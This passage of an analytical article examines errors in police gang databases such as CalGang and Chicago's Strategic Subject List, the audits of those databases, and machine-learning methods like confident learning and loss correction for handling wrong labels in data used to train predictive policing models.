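When discovered and reported crimes are weighted equally, the loop adds only about one percentage point to Region B's share. The error would be larger if the crime rates differed more, or if people in one region reported fewer of the crimes they suffered. But a system that relies heavily on victims' reports is unlikely to produce the runaway feedback seen in the simplest version.

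PredPol, the commercial system that Ensign and colleagues studied, predicts where crime will occur. In January 2019, Los Angeles police made 24,247 visits to PredPol locations, and about 74 percent lasted less than a minute, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. Officers on such short visits will rarely discover crimes to feed back into the system.

The objection is much weaker for gang labels, because people call the police about robberies but seldom to report that someone has joined a gang. Almost all gang entries start with something that police saw, heard or wrote down, so the bottom rows of the table are the closest match. However, the urn can hold any number of crimes, while police can list each resident only once, so a heavily policed district eventually runs out of people to add.

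Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of records from places that police visit more. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in one region and 10 percent in the other, the system keeps one in ten of the crimes they discover in the first and nine in ten of those in the second. Two regions with equal crime rates then contribute equally. To do the same for gang entries, an analyst would need to know how often police had stopped people in each place, including stops that gang databases omit because officers saw nothing to record.

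### Where bad data and prediction overlapped

Richardson and colleagues identified 13 American jurisdictions, including Chicago, New York and Boston, where police developed or used a predictive system around the time of an official investigation, court settlement or similar finding about corrupt, biased or illegal policing. They compared the dates and found that in nine jurisdictions, data from the period of unlawful policing had been available to the system. The evidence from the other four was inconclusive.

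They examined three places more closely. In Chicago, they found strong evidence that the Strategic Subject List used data from such a period. They thought it extremely likely that New Orleans had done something similar, but secrecy kept them from establishing to what extent. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they found a high risk and too little public information to assess it properly.

The study shows exposure to bad data but does not measure how much error reached the predictions. The researchers did not count wrong records, retrain a model without them or check whether any predictions changed. They also selected places that had both a predictive system and a record of unlawful policing, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the two occur together.

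Exposure also doesn't mean that a system used gang labels. In 2015, the New York police signed a contract with Azavea, which made the HunchLab prediction system. Azavea's founder later wrote that the company would not use data about people, including their gang status. PredPol's maker says the system uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Bad records can still affect these systems, for example if officers misclassify crimes, but a false gang entry would not feed into them directly.

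| System | Role of the gang label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Subject List, Version 5 | Input | Documented |
| Crime and Victimization Risk Model | None directly; past gang enforcement may have affected the arrests it counted | Direct use ended; indirect effect suspected |
| Operation LASER | Five points toward selection | Documented |
| 2018 neural network | Target, and words in the narrative | Documented, in research only |
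| University of Chicago Crime Lab project, 2017 | May have come in through Strategic Subject List scores | Plan to use the scores documented; effect of gang labels suspected |
| HunchLab and PredPol | None | Makers say they use no such data |

Richardson and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate good police data from bad when the way police produced it is suspect. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, who helped build the 2018 neural network, disagrees. In a 2018 article they quote, he argued that researchers should work hard to detect and correct biases in police data instead of rejecting it "out of hand".

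Researchers can check a gang label only if they can see the evidence behind it. California's auditors could open the files and find unsupported entries. The researchers who built Chicago's model received data without names, and police matched the scores to people afterward. This protected privacy, but it meant the researchers could not have traced a doubtful gang label to its source.

### How labels travel between agencies

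Other agencies can rely on a gang label without knowing how weak it is. In the cases from Chicago, Boston and California, immigration authorities, courts and agencies screening job applicants used gang labels. Anyone who acts on a label may create a new record, such as an asylum decision or a rejected application, that remains after police delete the original entry.

When agencies share a risk score, they can pass on a gang label in a form that the recipient can't recognise. Under a 2015 agreement, Chicago police gave the county sheriff's office access to Strategic Subject List scores, which the office used in anti-violence programmes. The police also sometimes sent prosecutors records that contained a defendant's score. Daily emails to the mayor's office about shootings sometimes mentioned whether the people involved had a score.

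A prosecutor who sees the label "gang member" can ask police how they know, but a score alone doesn't show whether a gang label raised it. To work out what the score would be without the label, the prosecutor would need the model's weights. Senior police staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access to the scores. In fact, outside agencies did have access, and their staff later told the office that they had received no guidance on using the scores.

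LASER's own data seem to have been shared less widely. The inspector general's office in Los Angeles found that the LAPD generally did not share them outside the department, except with research partners. The field interview cards used in assigning points were in software made by Palantir, which also supplied Southern California's regional intelligence centre and federal immigration authorities. It is reasonable to suspect that some cards reached other agencies through Palantir's software, but having the same supplier does not prove it.

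### Why deletion leaves copies and models unchanged

Deleting a gang entry from a police database doesn't automatically change copies exported earlier, scores a model has already calculated, or the model itself.

The simplest way for gang labels to reach new prediction systems is through copies of the data. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* (2017) is a public dataset that includes gang affiliation. Its entry in the federal data catalogue, last modified in September 2020, still offered it for download almost 11 months after police ended the programme. Anyone can train a new model on these labels, because a model can learn from them without people's names.

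In Los Angeles, even finding all the copies of the Chronic Offender Program's bulletins would be hard. Some areas printed a separate bulletin for each person in the program, others put everyone on one sheet, and the department had no policy on how long to keep them. The inspector general's staff closely examined 101 people's cases and received no bulletin for 42 of them. Nobody could say whether those bulletins had existed or who might still have a copy.

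Scores can also outlast the system that produced them. From March 2015, Chicago officers mentioned Strategic Subject List scores in the written part of arrest reports. Deleting the score column from a database is much easier than finding every mention in years of free text. A newer model trained on those reports could learn from a score partly based on a gang label, even if its developers had excluded both the score column and the gang database.

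When the risk models ended, the Chicago Office of Inspector General advised police to remove the scores from their databases, revise their orders and cut off outside access, including indirect access through documents. An undated Chicago Police Department web page still lists a person's risk under the Crime and Victimization Risk Model as a factor for a custom notification, though the page may just be out of date.

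A trained model is the hardest to correct because its weights stay the same until someone retrains it. In the earlier two-district example, the model learned from data that listed 12.1 percent of District B's residents as gang members. If police deleted all 760 false entries there, the listed share would fall to 4.5 percent, but the model would still predict a 12.1 percent probability of gang membership for every resident, including people who had never been in the database.

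The agency that deletes the labels may not control the model trained on them. When Chicago police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they planned to end the programme, they had not yet received the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. They could withdraw the scores, but they would have needed the institute's help to retrain the model on corrected labels.

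## What audits of the records can catch

Someone has to find the wrong labels before a model can be retrained on corrected ones. Investigators have looked for them in four ways: tracing entries back to documents, searching a whole database for impossible values, checking whether police followed their own approval process, and comparing officers' cards with video. The table lists the kinds of error each method can find.

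| Error | Tracing documents | Impossible values | Approval process | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document supports the entry | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| An officer wrote down an admission that nobody made | No | No | No | Yes, if a camera was on |
| The person met the criteria but never joined a gang | No | No | No | No |
| The person has left the gang | No | Flags old entries | Flags overdue reviews | No |
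| Police never listed a real gang member | No | No | No | No |

### Tracing entries to documents

The California auditors mostly checked CalGang entries against the officers' own paperwork, but sometimes they also consulted records the officers had not written. For example, Los Angeles police had listed one gang member as arrested on a particular date, but his criminal history contained no arrest that day.

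The auditors generally accepted what officers had written. They would therefore fail an officer who saw two gang members together but forgot to write it down, and pass one who invented an admission and put it on a card.

This matters most for admissions, because agencies relied on them more than on any other criterion. The California State Auditor (2016) calculated that 58 percent of people in CalGang were there at least partly because they had supposedly admitted gang membership to an officer. Unless someone recorded the conversation, the officer's note may be the only evidence of what the person said.

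The audit therefore can't establish how many labels were false. Of the 100 people in the sample, 13 had labels without adequate support. That result is consistent with 3 percent of the labels being false, if ten of the 13 and all of the other 87 were gang members. It is also consistent with 42 percent being false, if none of the 13 and only 58 of the other 87 were gang members.

### Why 13 percent is not a statewide rate

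The auditors chose the four agencies based on location, number of CalGang users, number of listed gang members, and whether they had answered a survey. They then selected 25 people from each agency, regardless of how many people it had listed. In explaining their methods, the auditors do not describe these samples as random.

Even if they were, the results for each agency would be imprecise. The last column of the table gives 95 percent intervals, which are ranges calculated so that they contain the true rate in about 95 percent of random samples.

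| Agency | People without adequate support, out of 25 | 95% interval for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara | 1 (4%) | 1% to 20% |
| Los Angeles | 2 (8%) | 2% to 25% |
| Santa Ana | 3 (12%) | 4% to 30% |
| Sonoma | 7 (28%) | 14% to 48% |

The combined rate also depends on the agencies' sizes. If Los Angeles had 70 percent of the people listed by the four agencies and the others had 10 percent each, the combined rate would be 10 percent. If Sonoma had the 70 percent instead, the combined rate would be 22 percent.

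A simple random sample of 100 people from the whole state would have avoided the problem of size, but with 13 failures the interval would still have been about 8 to 21 percent, or about 12,000 to 31,000 people in a database of 150,000.

The agency named in an audit also may not have made the mistakes. San Jose police made most of the entries in the Santa Clara sample, and other agencies in Sonoma's region were responsible for nearly half of the unsupported criteria there.

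An audit that samples only people listed in CalGang cannot find those whom police wrongly left out. The auditors could have tested for omissions, but they had already found so many faults that they stopped testing and judged the data "not sufficiently reliable". Such a test could take a sample of arrest reports and interview cards and check whether the people in them who met the criteria were in CalGang. It would still miss gang members whom police had never documented.

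### Searching for impossible values

A computer can search every record in a database for impossible values, so the auditors did not need a sample for this check. This is how they found the 42 people whom police had apparently entered in CalGang before their first birthday, 28 of them partly for admitting gang membership. They also found telephone numbers in the field for a person's city, and more than 100 versions of "Los Angeles", including "Los Angeleses".

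In the 42 records that list babies as gang members, someone most likely typed the wrong birth date for an older person, who may well have been a gang member. The records are good evidence of careless data entry and weak checking, but not of false gang labels.

We also can't work out from the 42 babies how many birth dates were wrong. A clerk who typed 1987 instead of 1978 would have produced a believable age that no search could flag. If mistyped birth years were spread evenly over 60 years, about one mistake in 60 would make the person look like a baby, and 42 babies would imply roughly 2,500 wrong dates. But if clerks tended to enter the date of the police stop as the birth date, nearly every mistake would make the person look like a baby, and the total might be close to 42.

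Chicago's inspector general reported in 2019 that some entries in the city's gang records named no gang and that officers had entered insults as people's occupations. The missing names are the more serious problem for an analyst, because no one can confirm or refute that a person belongs to an unnamed gang. The insults suggest that officers didn't take the form seriously and that no supervisor corrected the entries, but they don't show whether the people were in gangs.

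California now prohibits agencies from entering anyone under 13, and the California Department of Justice reports that CalGang no longer contains anyone that young. Software can easily enforce rules like this. They make a database look much cleaner but remove none of the false labels that look plausible.

### Checking who approved an entry

New York once required four people to approve an entry: the officer's supervisor, a more senior official, the detective who ran the database and that detective's supervisor. OIG-NYPD found that one person had filled more than one role in about 10 percent of the 494 entries it sampled. In some cases the same person had nominated someone, reviewed the nomination and endorsed it.

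The problem was worse in a sample of 19 children whom police had entered at 13 or 14. In seven cases, the form listed the same person as nominating officer and approving supervisor. Police had also abolished a panel that had reviewed every nomination of a minor, and the inspector general's staff could not determine when or why.

The number of people who approved an entry does not establish whether it is correct. Police approved some forms on which the officer had written only a request to add the person, with no reason. One narrative read, in full, "Activate [Name of Subject] to RGTM."

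Checking whether police followed the rules can uncover problems that checking for supporting documents would miss. Sixteen of the 19 children had sealed arrests on their forms, and police had kept some other people in the database because of recent arrests that appeared to be sealed. State law generally bars police from using sealed records. An auditor who looked only for supporting documents might have passed these entries, because the arrests had happened and the paperwork existed. The police department said it did not consider sealed arrests when evaluating people, but it did not dispute that they appeared on the forms, where its software copied them automatically.

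The New York sample probably makes the database look better documented than it was. The inspector general's staff first drew entries from 2013 to 2022 and found many forms had too little explanation. Police told them officers had been writing fuller narratives since 2018, so the staff drew a larger sample from 2018 onward. This was a sensible way to judge recent practice, but it left out the older entries, which were likely the worst documented.

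The staff also worked mainly from the forms, and officers often had not attached the social media posts they cited. A reviewer with only the form can see when an officer gave no reason, but has a much harder time telling whether a stated reason was true.

### Comparing cards with video

If the California auditors had traced an entry to one of the Los Angeles cards with an invented admission, the entry would have matched the card. Video can expose a false source document, as it did in the Metropolitan Division case. Police internal affairs officers ran that video investigation and the department's inspector general monitored it, according to HeySoCal's *Charges dismissed against 2 LAPD officers accused of falsifying gang records* (2022).

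Los Angeles did fairly well in the 2016 audit. Only two of the 25 people reviewed there lacked adequate support. Four years later, the state told police not to use any Los Angeles entries. Officers wrote the cards in the criminal case after the audit, so the auditors could not have caught them, but a second audit of the same kind would probably have passed them.

A false card also casts doubt on the officer's other work. After the officers were charged, prosecutors began reviewing the felony cases they had worked on during their careers, including 206 for Braxton Shaw and 296 for Michael Coblentz. Prosecutors planned to write to more than 750 defendants. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* reports that the 15 dismissals in one day brought the total to 24. Prosecutors refused to drop other cases where an uncharged partner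 could testify instead.

These dismissals show the value of knowing who made a record. Prosecutors could look up every case an officer had worked on, but an analyst who has only a column of 1s and 0s cannot tell which labels that officer assigned. The dismissals came before the charges against Coblentz collapsed, and they do not show that the defendants were innocent or that police had mislabeled them.

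Auditors can't use video to check stops that nobody filmed, and Metropolitan Division officers stopped more than 63,000 cars in 2017, the year before they generally had body cameras. Where footage exists, reviewing it may take less work than it seems. At ten minutes per card, ten reviewers each working 2,000 hours a year could check the division's 44,000 cards from 2018 and 2019 in less than five months. They would learn whether people had said what officers claimed, but not whether those people were in a gang.

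### How easily a random audit misses false entries

Before California's reforms, the agencies that ran CalGang were supposed to audit 330 of their more than 150,000 records each year. Suppose that 43 records were false, the same as the number of people prosecutors accused Shaw of falsely labeling. The example is hypothetical because the court convicted him on only six counts and only some of the 43 people were entered in CalGang, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024).

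The chance that a random sample of 330 includes none of the 43 is about

(1 − 330/150,000)^43 = 0.91.

The audit would therefore have only a 9 percent chance of including at least one of them. Over the five years before the entries expired, the chance would rise to about 38 percent. To have a 95 percent chance in a single year, the agencies would have to audit about 10,100 records.

Even after selecting a false entry, an auditor who compared it with the officer's card would find that they matched and move on.

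Sampling each officer's entries separately works much better. If the same officer had made 200 entries, including the 43 false ones, a random sample of ten would include at least one false entry about 92 percent of the time. An auditor who checked ten entries from each officer against video would have a good chance of catching anyone who lied this often. This is possible only if the database records which officer supplied the information, not just which clerk typed it in.

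A small random audit can reveal widespread errors if the people doing it are willing to find them. The agencies' own audits failed to expose the wider problem even though their samples were large enough. If 13 percent of entries lacked support, each year's random sample of 330 would contain about 43 unsupported entries. Even at 4 percent, the lowest rate the state auditors found at any agency, it would contain about 13. But the regional administrators were auditing their own records and reporting the results orally to a committee of their peers. According to the California State Auditor, the minutes lacked enough detail about what the agencies had done about any problems.

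### The dispute over harm

OIG-NYPD found no evidence that New York's gang database had harmed anyone. It acknowledged that the database might be harmless, but warned that harm could be hidden because people don't know they are listed and because police also keep gang information elsewhere.

Critics blame the lack of evidence on police secrecy. Advocacy groups told the inspector general's staff that being listed could lead to closer police surveillance, higher bail, eviction from public housing, immigration problems, or worse treatment by schools and employers. Lawyers complained that they couldn't easily find out whether their clients were listed.

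The groups described several people who believed the database had hurt them, and the staff confirmed that three of them were in it. One had spent more than 18 months in jail after a mass arrest. Many of the more serious charges did not hold up, and the person pleaded guilty to a marijuana offence. Another said prosecutors had demanded information about gangs during plea negotiations in a case that was eventually dismissed. The third blamed the listing for bad encounters with police.

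Prosecutors told the inspector general's staff that a listing does not affect charges or plea negotiations. The office did not determine whether listings had affected either. It said a proper answer would require following listed people over time and separating the effects of the listing from those of other factors, such as earlier convictions. It considered this beyond the scope of its review.

The critics are right that the finding is weak, because nobody did a study that could have detected harm. But the police have a point that deleting a database entry may not change how precinct officers treat someone they already believe is in a gang. The department also said it had never given records from the database to an outside agency. If that is true, New York's labels did not go directly to immigration authorities the way Chicago's did.

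An entry could affect someone directly in at least one way, because an officer who searches for a driver's name during a stop can see the listed gang. Researchers could study what happens after such searches if police kept suitable logs. The office found, mainly from conversations with advocacy groups, that fear of being listed had damaged trust in the police, whether or not those who were afraid were in the database.

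None of this is evidence of whether the labels are accurate, because a correct label can ruin someone's chance of a job, and nobody may notice a false one before it expires.

### What followed the California audit

California's legislature acted on all nine recommendations addressed to it, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations*. The 2017 statute that put the state Department of Justice in charge of CalGang also required regular audits and an annual public report.

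The auditors had asked the agencies to review every gang and every person in CalGang, which would have given a much better picture than the sample of 100 people did. They list both reviews as only partially implemented. Sonoma, which had the most people in the sample whose inclusion was unsupported, refused to review its entries or revise its policies. It said that it already met or exceeded the legal guidelines, and that following the recommendations would force it to stop running its region.

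Santa Clara carried out its review after a delay. In October 2016 it expected to finish by March 2017, but by August 2017 it had not started and was aiming for spring 2018, according to its replies in the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 27 Responses*.

In 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, barred police across the state from using any of the thousands of records that Los Angeles officers had entered, the Los Angeles Times reported. The ban excluded correct labels along with false ones. Most of the criminal cases against the officers later failed, and the lack of a definition of "admitted" helped the officers in court. But that lack is also a good reason to distrust the admissions in the database, so the failed cases are weak evidence that Becerra overreacted.

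The state now audits a much larger share of CalGang. In the year to September 2024, it selected 750 of about 13,700 records, according to the California Department of Justice's *AG Annual Report CalGang 2024*. If 43 records in a database of that size were false, a random sample of 750 would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one, compared with 9 percent under the old system.

Of the 750 records, 728 passed, 15 failed and seven expired before the audit was complete. The failure rate was 2 percent, compared with 13 percent in 2016. The records are probably better documented now, because many older entries have expired and agencies know the state may ask for the files. However, the two audits used different rules and samples, so the difference does not reliably measure improvement. The state's auditors also check entries against source documents, so they too would pass a false entry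 if the documents supported it.

Gangs failed the audit much more often than people did. The state finished auditing 615 gangs that year and failed 154 of them, or 25 percent, mostly because they did not meet the requirements for listing as a gang. When a gang fails, agencies must also remove its members. A person's file can therefore contain strong evidence of membership in a group that never belonged in the database or no longer does.

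CalGang has meanwhile become much smaller. It had 24,031 records in September 2022, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2022*. The table gives later counts from the department's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2023* and the 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Year to 30 September | Records added | Records expired | Records at the end |
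|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,956 | 6,743 | 19,146 |
| 2024 | 1,600 | 7,137 | 13,691 |
| 2025 | 1,982 | 5,650 | 9,948 |

Over the three years, 13,992 more records expired than were added, which accounts for all but 91 of the drop in the total. Audits, appeals and other removals therefore directly reduced the total very little, and the gangs that failed their audits must have had few listed members. In 2024, agencies received 25 requests for removal and granted four.

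The fall in new entries matters as much as expiry. Agencies added 17,607 people in 2014, almost nine times the number of records they added in 2025. The rules may have discouraged weak entries, as the notice requirement for minors seems to have done. But agencies may also have moved their gang records to systems that the state does not audit, and CalGang's annual counts would fall in either case.

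## What tests of the data and the model can catch

A developer who trains a model on gang database entries usually has only an exported table, not the files that auditors could request. With the table's descriptive columns and labels, the developer can look for labels that don't fit the general pattern. To find systematic police errors, the developer needs more information, such as who made each entry or what independent reviewers conclude about a sample.

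| Test | What it needs besides the columns and labels | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Nothing | Labels that differ from those of similar people |
| Loss correction | The labels' error rates | No individual errors, but it can correct the model's probabilities |
| Incentive tests | Officer, unit, criteria and dates for each entry; dates of policy changes | Batches of entries that deserve a closer look |
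| Reference sample | Independent reviewers, and people on and off the list | Error rates for each group |
| Retraining without a suspect source | Officer and unit for each entry | How much the predictions depend on that source |
| Outside outcome | Records from another institution, such as a hospital | Predictions that don't match events |

### A history for every label

A label's provenance is its history, which an exported dataset usually leaves out. The table shows a possible provenance record for the hypothetical 19-year-old whom police saw outside a house with two listed gang members.

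| Field | Example | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and unit | Officer 4417, gang unit | Compare officers, or leave out a suspect source |
| Person who typed the entry | Clerk 12 | Separate typing errors from false reports |
| Criteria and rule in force | Association and gang area, 2015 rule | Find entries that rest on weak grounds |
| Source document | Interview card 88213, no video | Ask for the card |
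| Dates of stop and entry | 3 May and 29 May 2015 | Look for clusters |
| Reviewer and date | None | Find entries nobody checked |
| Expiry | 3 May 2020 | Leave out entries that have expired |
| Later changes | 11 June 2017: seen with a listed member, expiry moved to 11 June 2022 | Find entries that only weak contacts have kept alive |

For association entries, the record should also identify the companions. If one of them turns out to be mislabeled, the developer can find everyone police listed because of him.

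Most of this information is already on the interview card, so recording it for new entries should take little extra work. For many old entries, nobody can reconstruct it, because agencies lost the documents or never wrote them. Even a label with a complete history may be wrong, because the original card may be false.

Existing documentation standards mostly describe a dataset as a whole. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", which cover why someone created a dataset, how they collected and labeled it, and who maintains it. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, makes similar descriptions machine-readable. A datasheet for CalGang could accurately list the ten criteria officers applied, but a developer couldn't use it to tell which labels came from an officer who made up admissions of gang membership.

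### Tests for the effect of incentives

A developer with provenance records can look for patterns that quotas and deadlines might produce in the data. One test compares officers who work the same area on the same shifts.

| Officer | Stops | Gang cards | Gang cards that cite an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 15 | 9 |
| B | 200 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 200 | 18 | 11 |
| D | 200 | 44 | 39 |

The first three officers wrote gang cards in 7.5 percent of their stops. At that rate, an officer would write more than 24 cards by chance only about once in 100 times, and Officer D wrote 44. D also cited an admission on 89 percent of those cards, compared with 60 percent for the others. But D may work with a gang detective, or dispatchers may send D to calls that involve gangs. Checking ten of the 39 admissions against video would help show whether D's high numbers come from such assignments or from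 false records.

In a department of 500 honest officers, about five would cross the same threshold by chance, so the comparison alone can't justify discarding an officer's labels. It also can't detect habits that a whole unit shares, because if A, B and C had all been inventing admissions at D's rate, none of the four would stand out.

A change in policy can reveal a shared habit. Suppose gang cards rise from 6 to 15 per 100 stops in the month when sergeants start counting them, while a similar unit without a count goes from 6 to 7. The count is the most obvious explanation, but commanders may have moved the first unit to a different corner that month, or a feud may have started where it patrols. The comparison is more convincing if several units adopt the count at different times and each unit's cards rise when it does.

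Officers under pressure may also stop looking once they have enough to make an entry. Suppose a database requires two criteria for entry, and 200 people have four recorded criteria, 300 have three and 900 have two. The large group with two could equally mean that officers searched for a second criterion until they found one, or that honest officers stopped writing when the form was complete. A developer can check which criterion was recorded second. If it is nearly always the vaguest one, such as frequenting a gang area, the honest explanation becomes less likely.

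Many people would score exactly ten under Boston's point system even without institutional pressure, because common combinations, such as an admission and one contact, add up to ten. The lack of such a cluster doesn't show that the labels are reliable, either. People in the California auditors' sample from the Los Angeles Police Department met more than eight criteria on average, yet the state later barred other agencies from using the department's entries.

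Entries may also cluster just before supervisors review an officer's performance, or just before an old entry expires. A clerk clearing a backlog would create the first pattern, so the record needs both the date of the stop and the date of entry. The second pattern could come from a conscientious detective who looks for fresh evidence when an entry is due to expire.

These tests take little effort once the records exist, but officers can learn to pass them, for example by writing down three criteria instead of two.

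### How confident learning looks for wrong labels

Without provenance, a developer can try confident learning, a widely used method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for finding label errors. It works in five steps:

1. Split the data into parts, such as four. Train a model on three and use it to predict the labels in the fourth, then rotate until every person has a prediction from a model that never saw his label.
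2. Set a threshold for each label. For "member", this is the average predicted probability of "member" among people who have that label.
3. Give each person the label whose threshold his probability reaches. If he reaches both, choose the more probable one. If he reaches neither, choose none.
4. Flag everyone whose chosen label differs from the recorded one.
5. Remove the flagged people and retrain, giving the remaining people in each category enough weight to make up for those removed.

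Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds the label errors exactly. The most important condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. This is reasonable for photographs of animals, where someone may confuse leopards with jaguars, but it fails for a gang database in which non-members in one district are more likely to be listed than non-members in another.

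In the earlier two-district example, each district has 10,000 residents, 500 of them gang members, and police wrongly list 1 percent of non-members in District A and 8 percent in District B. Suppose the data also contain a clue to gang membership that appears for 80 percent of members and 2 percent of non-members, and that police ignore it. The figures in the table are for a model that learns the recorded rates perfectly.

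| Group | Residents | Listed | False entries | Predicted probability of "member" | Entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the clue | 590 | 362 | 2 | 61% | 0 |
| A, without it | 9,410 | 183 | 93 | 1.9% | 183 |
| B, with the clue | 590 | 375 | 15 | 64% | 0 |
| B, without it | 9,410 | 835 | 745 | 8.9% | 0 |

The threshold is 31 percent for "member" and 93 percent for "non-member". People without the clue in District A have a 98 percent predicted probability of being non-members, so the method flags all 183 entries there, about half of which are correct. In District B, police have listed so many people without the clue that the same probability is only 91 percent. That is below the threshold, so the method flags none of the 745 false entries there.

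Among unlisted people who have the clue, the method also flags 443 as members whom police missed, but only 80 of them are members. After the developer removes everyone the method flagged, the share of people listed is 3.8 percent in District A and 12.4 percent in District B. The ratio between the districts should be 1, but it has grown from 2.2 to 3.3.

Hiding the district from the model would help a great deal here, because the method would then flag all 1,018 entries without the clue, of which 838 are false. But this works because the two districts have equal gang membership, which the developer doesn't know. In real data, other columns would often reveal the district anyway.

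### Correcting the training instead of the labels

Loss correction changes how the model learns from the labels without changing the labels themselves. The loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If developers know the labels' error rates, they can adjust the loss so that the model learns true probabilities from labels that contain errors.

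In forward correction, the model estimates the probability, η, that each person is truly a gang member. The training program converts η into the probability that police would have listed that person, α + (1 − α − β)η, and compares the result with the label. As before, α is the false-label rate and β is the miss rate.

Backward correction adjusts the loss itself. Let *L*₁ be the loss if a person's correct label is "member" and *L*₀ the loss if it is "non-member". For a listed person, the program uses

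((1 − α)*L*₁ − β*L*₀) / (1 − α − β).

For an unlisted person, it uses

((1 − β)*L*₀ − α*L*₁) / (1 − α − β).

Averaged over many people, the errors cancel and the result equals the loss on correct labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) introduced both corrections for neural networks and reports that the forward version often works better in practice. The paper also calls good estimates of the error rates a key condition, and leaves open whether the approach can handle errors that vary from case to case.

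When error rates vary between districts, correcting with the average rates can widen a false difference, even if those averages are accurate. Across the two districts, police wrongly list 855 of 19,000 non-members, or 4.5 percent, and miss 10 percent of members. Forward correction with those rates changes the recorded 5.45 percent in District A to 1.1 percent, and the 12.1 percent in District B to 8.9 percent. The average across the districts is now right, but the false difference between them has grown from twofold to eightfold. Using each district's own error rates would give the correct figure of 5 percent in both.

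### Recent results

Experiments on images confirm that consistent errors are harder to find than random ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. In some runs they chose the wrong labels at random, and in others they gave every mislabeled image from a class the same wrong label, that of a similar class. The table gives the AUC for separating wrong labels from right ones and the share of flagged labels that were wrong.

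| Data and kind of error | Labels wrong | Confident learning: AUC | Confident learning: flags correct | New method: AUC | New method: flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 0.998 | 96% | 0.995 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, consistent | 20% | 0.919 | 77% | 0.992 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 20% | 0.994 | 76% | 0.993 | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, consistent | 40% | 0.691 | 56% | 0.935 | 95% |

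The last row has twice as many errors as the row above it, but that can't explain the whole drop. With 60 percent random errors in CIFAR-100, confident learning still had an AUC of 0.967.

The new method identifies which of a trained model's weights each example would change, and compares this pattern with the average for each label. It checks 5,000 images in less than half a minute. It also works after a model has memorised its wrong labels, when simpler checks fail. On CIFAR-10, fully trained models' predictions differed from no more than 2 percent of the labels, although between 8 and 58 percent of the labels were wrong.

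The method was much weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.72, and Li and colleagues did not test it on administrative records. I expect it to do even worse on gang labels, because 63 percent of the entries in a place like District B are false, so the average pattern for "member" there would partly describe non-members.

Studies of tabular data give no reason to expect an easy fix. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, combined eight detectors and used a model to weight them for each dataset. On average, the combination did about as well as confident learning alone. They also placed the errors where a simple model was least sure of the label, which resembles the mistakes of a confused annotator more than those of a police department. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled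 Corruptions*, built 90 test settings and found that both the structure and the number of errors mattered. Two popular training methods failed in some settings, although they had worked with similar amounts of error from a different source.

### Estimating error rates from a reference sample

A developer can't determine the error rates from the recorded data, so it needs independent reviewers to judge a reference sample of people on and off the list, for example 600 residents of District B. The reviewers could use video, court files and interviews, without seeing what police recorded.

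| Group | Residents | Reviewed | Reviewers' finding | Estimate for the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 1,210 | 200 | 126 are not members | 762 false entries |
| Not listed | 8,790 | 400 | 2 are members | 44 missed members |

The district then has an estimated 9,508 non-members (762 + 8,746), so α is 762/9,508, or 8.0 percent. It has an estimated 492 members (448 + 44), so β is 44/492, or 8.9 percent.

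The estimate of α is fairly precise, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 9 percent. The estimate of β depends on just two people, and its interval runs from about 3 to 26 percent, but β has less influence on the correction. With α at 8 percent, varying β across that interval gives a corrected membership rate between 4.6 and 6.2 percent, compared with the recorded 12.1 percent.

An anonymous survey could replace the reviews of unlisted people. If it found that 5 percent of residents belonged to gangs, the developer could combine that figure with the reviews of listed people and get an α of 8.0 percent and a β of about 10 percent. The survey would avoid the serious intrusion of investigating 400 people whom police have never listed. But β would rise to 25 percent if the survey found 6 percent instead, and gang members may not answer honestly.

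At three hours a person, 600 reviews would take 1,800 hours, or most of a year for one reviewer. Error rates probably vary with the number of police stops as well as the district, so dividing each of ten districts into three levels of stops would require 18,000 reviews for the same precision in each group. Reviewers will also disagree about who counts as a member. Having two reviewers judge each case separately would show how often they disagree, but if both trust the same mistaken informant, they will agree on the wrong answer.

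### Retraining without a suspect source

If one unit's entries look unreliable, a developer can leave them out and train the model again. This can help if someone has correctly identified the errors. Li and colleagues removed flagged images from 11 sets of noisy data and retrained two kinds of model on each. Accuracy on a test set rose in all 22 cases, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points.

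Leaving out a police unit's entries is riskier, because it also removes correct labels. Suppose one unit made 1,000 of the 1,210 entries in District B, and 700 of those were false. Without the unit's entries, the district has 210 listed people among 9,000, or 2.3 percent. The model previously overestimated the risk in District B, but now estimates it at less than half of District A's. Changing the 1,000 labels to "non-member" would be slightly worse, because it would make 300 correct labels wrong.

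A developer who used CalGang after the state barred Los Angeles police entries would have had this problem on a larger scale, because many of the city's gang members would have been missing from the data while other cities' members remained.

Retraining without the unit's entries is therefore more useful as a test than as a repair. If the predictions barely change, the unit's errors probably have little effect on the model. If the predictions change a lot, the developer knows which entries to send to reviewers first. The test takes one extra round of training, but the developer must know which officer or unit assigned each label.

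### Checking predictions against events police do not record

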